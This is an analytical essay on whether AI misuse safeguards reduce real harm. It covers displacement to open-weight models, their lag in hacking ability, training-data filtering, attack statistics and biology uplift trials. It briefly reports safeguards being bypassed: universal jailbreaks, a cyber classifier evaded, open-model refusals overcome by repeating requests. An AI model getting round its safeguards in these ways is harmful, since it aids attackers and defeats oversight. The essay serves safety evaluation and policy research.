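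Each company also sees only the part of an operation that passes through its own services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that offenders seldom stay on one platform and sometimes use several AI models. An earlier edition (2025) linked an operation that Anthropic had exposed to one that OpenAI had already disrupted. Adding up the companies' cases would count such an operation twice and leave out people who use only models running on their own computers.

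Reports of disrupted misuse can't establish that the risks remain manageable, because a successful operation that nobody noticed would not appear in them. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, the biosecurity specialist David Stiefel concludes that the risks do remain manageable because companies, researchers and governments are investing in safeguards and detection. He also welcomes the September report as real evidence in a debate full of hypotheticals, which it is.

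Companies decide both what counts as misuse and which cases to publish. In *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says that labs have to make value judgements for society without democratic oversight. The problem is greatest in biology, where experts might disagree about whether a project is defensive medicine or reckless research.

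### What "disrupted" means

In its chapter on weapons, Anthropic defines disruption as banning "every account we could link to the actor", which it says shut down the whole operation. Banning the accounts can't undo what the offenders have already done, and they sometimes keep tools that work without Claude.

| Operation | How far it had got |
|---|---|
| Russian espionage | Mail from at least eight organisations, and more than 300,000 identity records from a North African authority |
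| Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters gang | More than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records |
| Lone French-speaking activist | Access to the internal systems of at least 14 of 42 targets |
| Fake dating apps | Conversations with at least 25,000 people in two weeks |
| Weapons developers in Yemen | A test launch of a guided rocket, which apparently failed |
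| French agency's fake news sites | At least 8,913 articles, with little response from real readers |
| Surveillance platform for Gulf customers | A pilot, with no evidence that its later stages reached real targets |

Anthropic caught the last two cases before they had much visible effect, which shows that a provider can sometimes act early. Anthropic has an advantage over social media companies because propagandists may plan a campaign with Claude before they post anything. In the first four cases, people had already lost data or been deceived. The developers in Yemen had built simulation software that they could run offline, so they kept some of what Claude had helped them make even after the ban ended their access to it.

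### Do the findings improve the safeguards?

Nearly every case in the September report ends with a statement that Anthropic used its findings to strengthen its safeguards. The report describes a few specific changes. Anthropic introduced classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development, and it made Claude's hidden reasoning harder to extract after learning how Chinese labs had been copying it. Sharing information has also helped, since OpenAI's tip led Anthropic to the Kenyan operation.

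Anthropic gives almost no figures for how much these changes helped. It has many of the original prompts, so it could run them through both the safeguards in place at the time and the current ones, then publish the share that each version stopped. New variations on the prompts would make a harder test, because offenders who return are likely to have changed their wording. The test would have to cover whole accounts as well as single requests.

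## Does blocking misuse on one model reduce harm overall?

Rerunning old prompts would show whether a lab's models had become harder to misuse, but not whether the people who wrote the prompts gave up. A blocked user can open another account, switch to a different company's model or download one that nobody monitors. This displacement can cancel much of what a safeguard achieves.

### From a weakness to a fall in harm

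Misuse research prevents harm only if several things happen in order: researchers find a weakness, the lab changes a safeguard in response, fewer attempts at misuse succeed, the blocked users don't succeed elsewhere, and victims suffer less. There is good evidence for the early steps but almost none for the last ones.

| Link | Best evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Research finds a weakness | Bounty hunters and government testers keep finding universal jailbreaks | Strong |
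| The lab changes a safeguard | Anthropic trained a new cyber classifier after Amazon's researchers got past the old one | Good for the cases labs publish, unknown for the rest |
| Fewer attempts succeed | Anthropic's first classifiers cut the success of test jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% | Good in tests, thin for real offenders |
| Blocked users don't succeed elsewhere | A few cases, in which the offenders mostly did move to other models | Weak, and discouraging |
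| Harm falls | No direct measurement | Missing |

A lab can test the first three links on its own systems. The fourth depends on what people do after they leave the service, which the lab can't see. Testing the fifth would require comparing the harm that occurred with the harm that would have occurred without the safeguard.

### How displacement changes the result

Suppose a new safeguard blocks 1,000 users who would each have done the same amount of harm with the model's help. If 70% of them move to another model that is 80% as useful to them, they still do 70% × 80% = 56% of the original harm. Harm therefore falls by 44%, but a lab that counted only blocked users would estimate a 100% reduction.

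In general, harm falls by a fraction 1 − *d* × *u*, where *d* is the share of blocked users who switch to an alternative and *u* is how useful that alternative is compared with the original. The table shows how much the result depends on *d* and *u*.

| Share who move | Alternative 50% as useful | 80% as useful | 95% as useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 85% | 76% | 72% |
| 70% | 65% | 44% | 34% |
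| 95% | 53% | 24% | 10% |

Harm here means only the extra harm that AI makes possible. A scammer who gives up on chatbots may keep running scams without them, and no safeguard on a model can prevent those scams.

Assuming that every user does equal harm probably overstates the safeguard's effect. Suppose instead that 50 of the 1,000 users account for 90% of the harm, and that all 50 move to another model, along with 650 of the others. The share who move is still 70%, but harm falls by only about 23%. A pattern like this seems likely because committed offenders have the most reason to look for another model.

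A model's usefulness for misuse is also hard to judge from a test score. An older model writes a good enough romance scam, so a scammer blocked from a newer one loses almost nothing by switching. A long attack on a company network is different because one failed step can end it. If any failed step ends the attack, a model that gets each of 20 steps right 99% of the time succeeds in 82% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time succeeds in only 36%.

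The effect on overall harm also depends on where blocked users go. If they choose another company's closed model, they face that company's safeguards. If they buy resold access to the same model, its classifiers still check each request, but monitoring over time works less well. If they run an open-weight model on their own computer, no one monitors their use. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) describes underground marketplaces that sell jailbroken models, custom models and AI-powered hacking services, so offenders do not need to set up a model themselves.

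Nobody has measured what share of blocked users switch to another model. Two of the operations in Anthropic's September report, the attempt to copy Fable and the platform behind the chikungunya request, switched to more permissive models after safeguards hindered them. Both were run by well-organised groups, and lone users may be more likely to give up after a refusal.

The best evidence on what attackers use now comes from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. In November 2026, it described a rise in AI-assisted attacks and attributed their low cost largely to freely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Open models and illegal resellers are two of the main routes around a lab's safeguards. The agency didn't say that these attackers had first tried a protected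 model and failed, and some may have started with open models because they cost less.

### How far do open-weight models trail closed ones?

The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones limits how long a closed model's safeguards can keep an ability out of reach. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute, estimates that the lag in hacking ability is four to seven months, based on two kinds of test in July 2026. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself, it matched a model nearly seven months older. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

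Other estimates of the lag are similar. Epoch AI's data insight of October 2026 put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* credits that insight to Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry. Epoch AI also found that the lag in general ability has averaged four months since January 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counted the days open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

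| Open-weight model | What the test measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's index of hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo | General ability | 177 days |

When the best models are improving quickly, a model that is only months behind can be much less capable. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a British and American test of hacking ability in July, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking at its release, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.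 If usefulness to attackers were proportional to the July scores, Kimi K3 would be about 42% as useful as a top model. If 70% of blocked users moved to it, harm would fall by about 70%, rather than 44%.

AISI reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro performs about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small, vetted group in June, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. Anyone could therefore download an ability that Anthropic had restricted to selected defenders about five months earlier. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held, while openly available hacking ability has risen.

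Attackers who switch models after being blocked may also save money. AISI estimated that one long run on a simulated network costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run.

### What can protect an open-weight model?

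Refusal training does little to prevent misuse once people have a model's weights. In AISI's tests, refusals by GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro barely hindered the testers. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by repeating the request a few times.

Removing dangerous material from the training data works better, at least for biology, because a model can't easily be made to reveal something it never learned. In the main experiment, reported in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats.

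Their filter had two stages, like the cascades that labs use on live traffic. The first stage checked each document for words on a blocklist, such as "pathogen", and passed those with fewer than two, which were more than 90% of the total. In the milder version of the filter, a small trained classifier then checked the flagged documents meant for the final phase of training and picked out which to remove. The stricter version removed every flagged document. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

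O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over 10,000 training steps. The models still resisted relearning it. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, usually fail within a few hundred steps. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

However, the models had only 6.9 billion parameters, while Kimi K3.1 Pro has around three trillion. A much larger model might infer more of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology. The researchers also measured knowledge with questions about harmless topics that stand in for dangerous ones, so the results don't show how much the filter would hinder someone trying to make a weapon.

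A more serious limit is that a filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied to it, for example through a search tool. The researchers found that circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, helped with this. But no combination of defenses they tried withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the relevant documents. Filtering is therefore most useful against people who don't know which documents they need.

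Hacking would be harder to filter out. A model learns to find security flaws largely by learning to program, and a developer can't remove programming ability without ruining the product. Moonshot tried to limit hacking in another way, announcing in October that it had reduced the offensive cyber capabilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The model still matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests.

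A developer can also delay publishing the weights. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company first offered K3.1 Pro through its own services and promised the weights by 4 November. That left less than two weeks in which it could monitor every user and still decide not to release the weights. A delay of several months would give outside testers time to examine a model and defenders time to use it.

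Hosting companies could provide another check on the misuse of very large models. A model with three trillion parameters takes up about 1.5 terabytes at four bits per parameter, far more than an ordinary computer's memory can hold. Most people will therefore have to rent access from a hosting company, which could run classifiers and close accounts. These measures would restrain casual users more than a state or a well-funded criminal group, and they would work only if most hosts took part. They would also become less effective as smaller models caught up in capability.

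All these measures depend on the developer or host choosing to adopt them. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models for cyber risk reportedly doesn't cover open-weight models so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

### What do the attack figures show?

The NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. Attackers had used agentic frameworks, programs that let an AI model plan and carry out a series of hacking steps, against organisations in several sectors. Their developers had intended them for testing a client's defences. The most prominent framework, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October.

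The frameworks work fast, search exhaustively and cost little, but the NCSC found that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness. The frameworks also gave the typical attacker no ability that wasn't available elsewhere. They are noisy, so defenders can detect them fairly easily for now. Following the agency's standard security advice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

AI-assisted attacks can increase without an equal increase in total attacks, because some criminals may have started using AI for work they used to do by hand. The NCSC's chief executive warned that attacks could soon rise to unprecedented levels. But Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in newly discovered flaws.

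By mid-November, organisations had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws in 2026, over twice the total for 2025, according to figures from the security firm VulnCheck reported by the French technology site Clubic. The share that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws roughly doubled, from 700 or fewer to about 1,400. These figures don't show how many victims each flaw produced. Attackers may also yet exploit flaws that researchers found only in October.

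Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) that GLM-5.3 had reached the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, and that little seemed to have changed more than a month after GLM-5.3's release. He concluded from this that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. A rush of critical flaws in widely used software followed, which people called Black October. Lambert largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it.

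His comparison doesn't account for the months that selected defenders had spent using Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws before GLM-5.3 came out. Attackers with the open model therefore faced better-protected software than they would have in April. The calm could mean that the danger was exaggerated or that the restricted release had worked.

Lambert's stronger point is that a software flaw does not lead directly to harm. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026), GLM-5.3 used public security fixes that had not yet reached Firefox users to build working attacks on six versions of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Someone who opened a malicious web page could have had files stolen without clicking on anything else. But a criminal would still have to get people to visit the page, steal something valuable and turn it into money. Browser makers can also shorten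 the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, which would help protect users whichever model an attacker used.

These figures can't isolate the effect of safeguards because too much changed at once. In the months around September, GLM-5.3 became available, hacking frameworks spread, and Anthropic relaxed one of its cyber restrictions. Companies were also repairing software faster than ever. Without safeguards on closed models, attacks might have risen much more or by the same amount.

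### What have trials of uplift in biology found?

Controlled trials avoid this problem by assigning people at random to work with or without AI. The largest laboratory trial is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Nobody taught either group how to use the equipment or told them which materials they needed.

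| Result | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Grew cells successfully | 55.3% | 68.8% |

The difference in the first row could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and got further through the intermediate steps. The researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and participants who used the models ordered their materials sooner but were no more likely to order the right ones.

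The trial didn't test safeguards, since the models ran without safety classifiers, but its results suggest how much a safeguard could achieve. If AI makes success 1.4 times as likely, a perfect safeguard would prevent about 29% of the successes among people who would otherwise have used AI, with a range from none to 62%. These figures are for models from mid-2025, and current ones are much more capable.

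Another trial, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), had 57 novices answer questions and do programming tasks on a computer. Such trials are cheaper and easier to repeat with each new model, but they can't show whether someone could do the same work in a laboratory. Anthropic's trial of weapons planning, which has the same limitation, found a much larger benefit from AI than the laboratory trial did.

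### Do cyber safeguards help defenders or hinder them?

The main argument for safeguards on closed models is that they delay misuse. AISI describes this delay as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Participants in Project Glasswing used this time to find thousands of serious software flaws. But the delay protects people only if someone fixes the flaws, and open-source maintainers have struggled to keep up.

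Safeguards also make misuse harder for attackers who switch to an open model, even if it is cheaper to run, because they have to use a weaker model, set it up and perhaps pay for many more failed attempts. The trade in resold access suggests that some attackers still find closed models worth the trouble. If open models served their purposes just as well, they would have little reason besides convenience to buy stolen or resold access.

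Deterring novices is the hardest benefit to judge. A person who needs a chatbot's help to write malware may give up after a refusal, but ready-made frameworks now handle much of the work that novices couldn't do themselves. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* argues that people used to spend years acquiring dangerous skills and absorbed a profession's ethics along the way, but AI gives them the ability without the training. The article acknowledges this danger but predicts that companies' guardrails will fail in the long term because small open models will offer the same advice.

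The opposing argument is that attackers can switch models more easily than defenders. A criminal can switch to an unfiltered model in an afternoon, while a hospital's security team may need approval from its lawyers before it uses a new supplier. If, for example, 70% of blocked attackers switch but only 20% of blocked defenders do, a safeguard that blocks both groups equally hinders defenders more than attackers. simeon_c similarly argues that companies would gain more than attackers from unrestricted models because companies are more law-abiding.

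Defenders can use open models too. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, has also warned that AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defence isn't yet reliable enough. If so, removing the safeguards for everyone could increase harm overall, even though it would also help defenders.

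The NCSC's findings weaken both sides' claims about everyday attacks. If attackers succeed with cheap open models against organisations that neglect basic security, stricter safeguards on Claude or ChatGPT won't stop them. Looser safeguards won't help those organisations much either, since they mostly need to install updates and protect passwords. Safeguards matter more for the newest and most difficult attacks, where open models are still months behind. The evidence therefore supports narrow restrictions on advanced offensive work, with quick access for verified defenders, rather than broad restrictions that interrupt ordinary debugging.

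### Why the answer may differ for biological weapons

Displacement could undermine safeguards less in biology than in hacking. Anthropic expects that a novice would need weeks or months of guidance, and each wrong answer can ruin an experiment that took days. Switching to a weaker model may therefore set the novice back more than it would a hacker, who finds out within seconds whether a program works and can quickly try again. The novice also has to obtain materials and learn to handle them, which no model can do for him.

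If the developers of open-weight models filtered the most dangerous biology out of their training data, a user blocked by a closed model would have fewer good alternatives. Without filtering, a closed model's safeguards would protect only until an open model caught up, as in hacking. The lag might not be the same four to seven months, because AISI warns that its results for hacking don't carry over to other abilities.

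Delay alone helps less in biology than in cybersecurity. A company can repair a software flaw within days, but developing and stockpiling a vaccine can take years. A five-month lead therefore gives defenders time to patch many software flaws but little time to prepare for biological threats.

Even so, safeguards are easier to justify in biology because a single successful attack could kill a great many people. A safeguard that prevents 44% of attempted frauds has an obvious benefit, though the other 56% still do a lot of harm. Reducing a very small chance of a pandemic by 44% could have an even larger benefit, but nobody would be able to observe it. If there would be one serious attack every 20 years on average without safeguards, any five-year period would still have a 78% chance of passing without one. A quiet period is therefore almost no evidence that the safeguards work.

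### Which studies could settle the question?

Labs could compare records to measure the share of banned users who move to another company. Each lab would scramble the payment details and device identifiers of users it had banned, then give them to a trusted third party, which would count how many appeared at another company within three months. The labs wouldn't need to reveal names to each other. The result would be a minimum, since it would miss careful offenders who change their details and people who switch to running models on their own computers. It could miss fewer people if companies that host open-weight models also took part.

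A lab could measure how useful the alternatives are by giving the best open-weight models the same tasks it received from operations it has disrupted. If GLM-5.3 completed 90% of the tasks that Claude had completed for an espionage group, banning the group would have hindered it little. Labs already have the requests, and a government institute could run the test if a lab preferred not to. Researchers could also track the prices of jailbroken accounts on underground markets. If prices rose after a lab tightened its safeguards, that would suggest that buyers had no equally good substitute.

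A staggered rollout could measure the effect on harm itself. Suppose a lab introduces a new classifier for romance scams in one language at a time, in random order. Researchers then compare the number of victims who go to the police in countries where people speak those languages. Victims report a scam whichever model wrote the messages, so the comparison accounts for scammers who switch to another model. However, one lab's model may be involved in only a small share of scams. If that share were 5%, even a perfect classifier couldn't reduce reports by more than 5%, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation, so several labs would have to introduce their classifiers together.

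Tracing incidents to models would show which safeguards are worth improving. Investigators who respond to a break-in sometimes recover access keys, prompts or the hacking framework. If they recorded the model used in a random sample of incidents, the public would learn how many attacks used a closed model, an open one or none. Famous cases would be a biased sample, because attacks often become famous because AI was involved. simeon_c has proposed that labs count the incidents involving their own models, but this would leave out attacks with open models and those where nobody can identify the model.

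For biology, researchers could extend the laboratory trial to four groups: one using only the internet, one using an unprotected closed model, one using the same model with its safeguards, and one using an open-weight model. Comparing the second and third groups would show what the safeguards prevent, and the fourth would show what blocked users could still achieve by switching to an open-weight model. If about 5% of novices complete the work unaided, each group would need roughly 430 people for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. The two groups in the trial by Hong and colleagues had 76 and 77 people. Measuring progress through the intermediate steps would require fewer participants.

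No trial can reproduce a real terrorist attack, but researchers can publish their predictions beforehand. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026) makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major terrorist attack using AI may happen. If labs published similar forecasts about their own safeguards, including which models they expect attackers to use, they would find it much harder to present whatever happened as a success.
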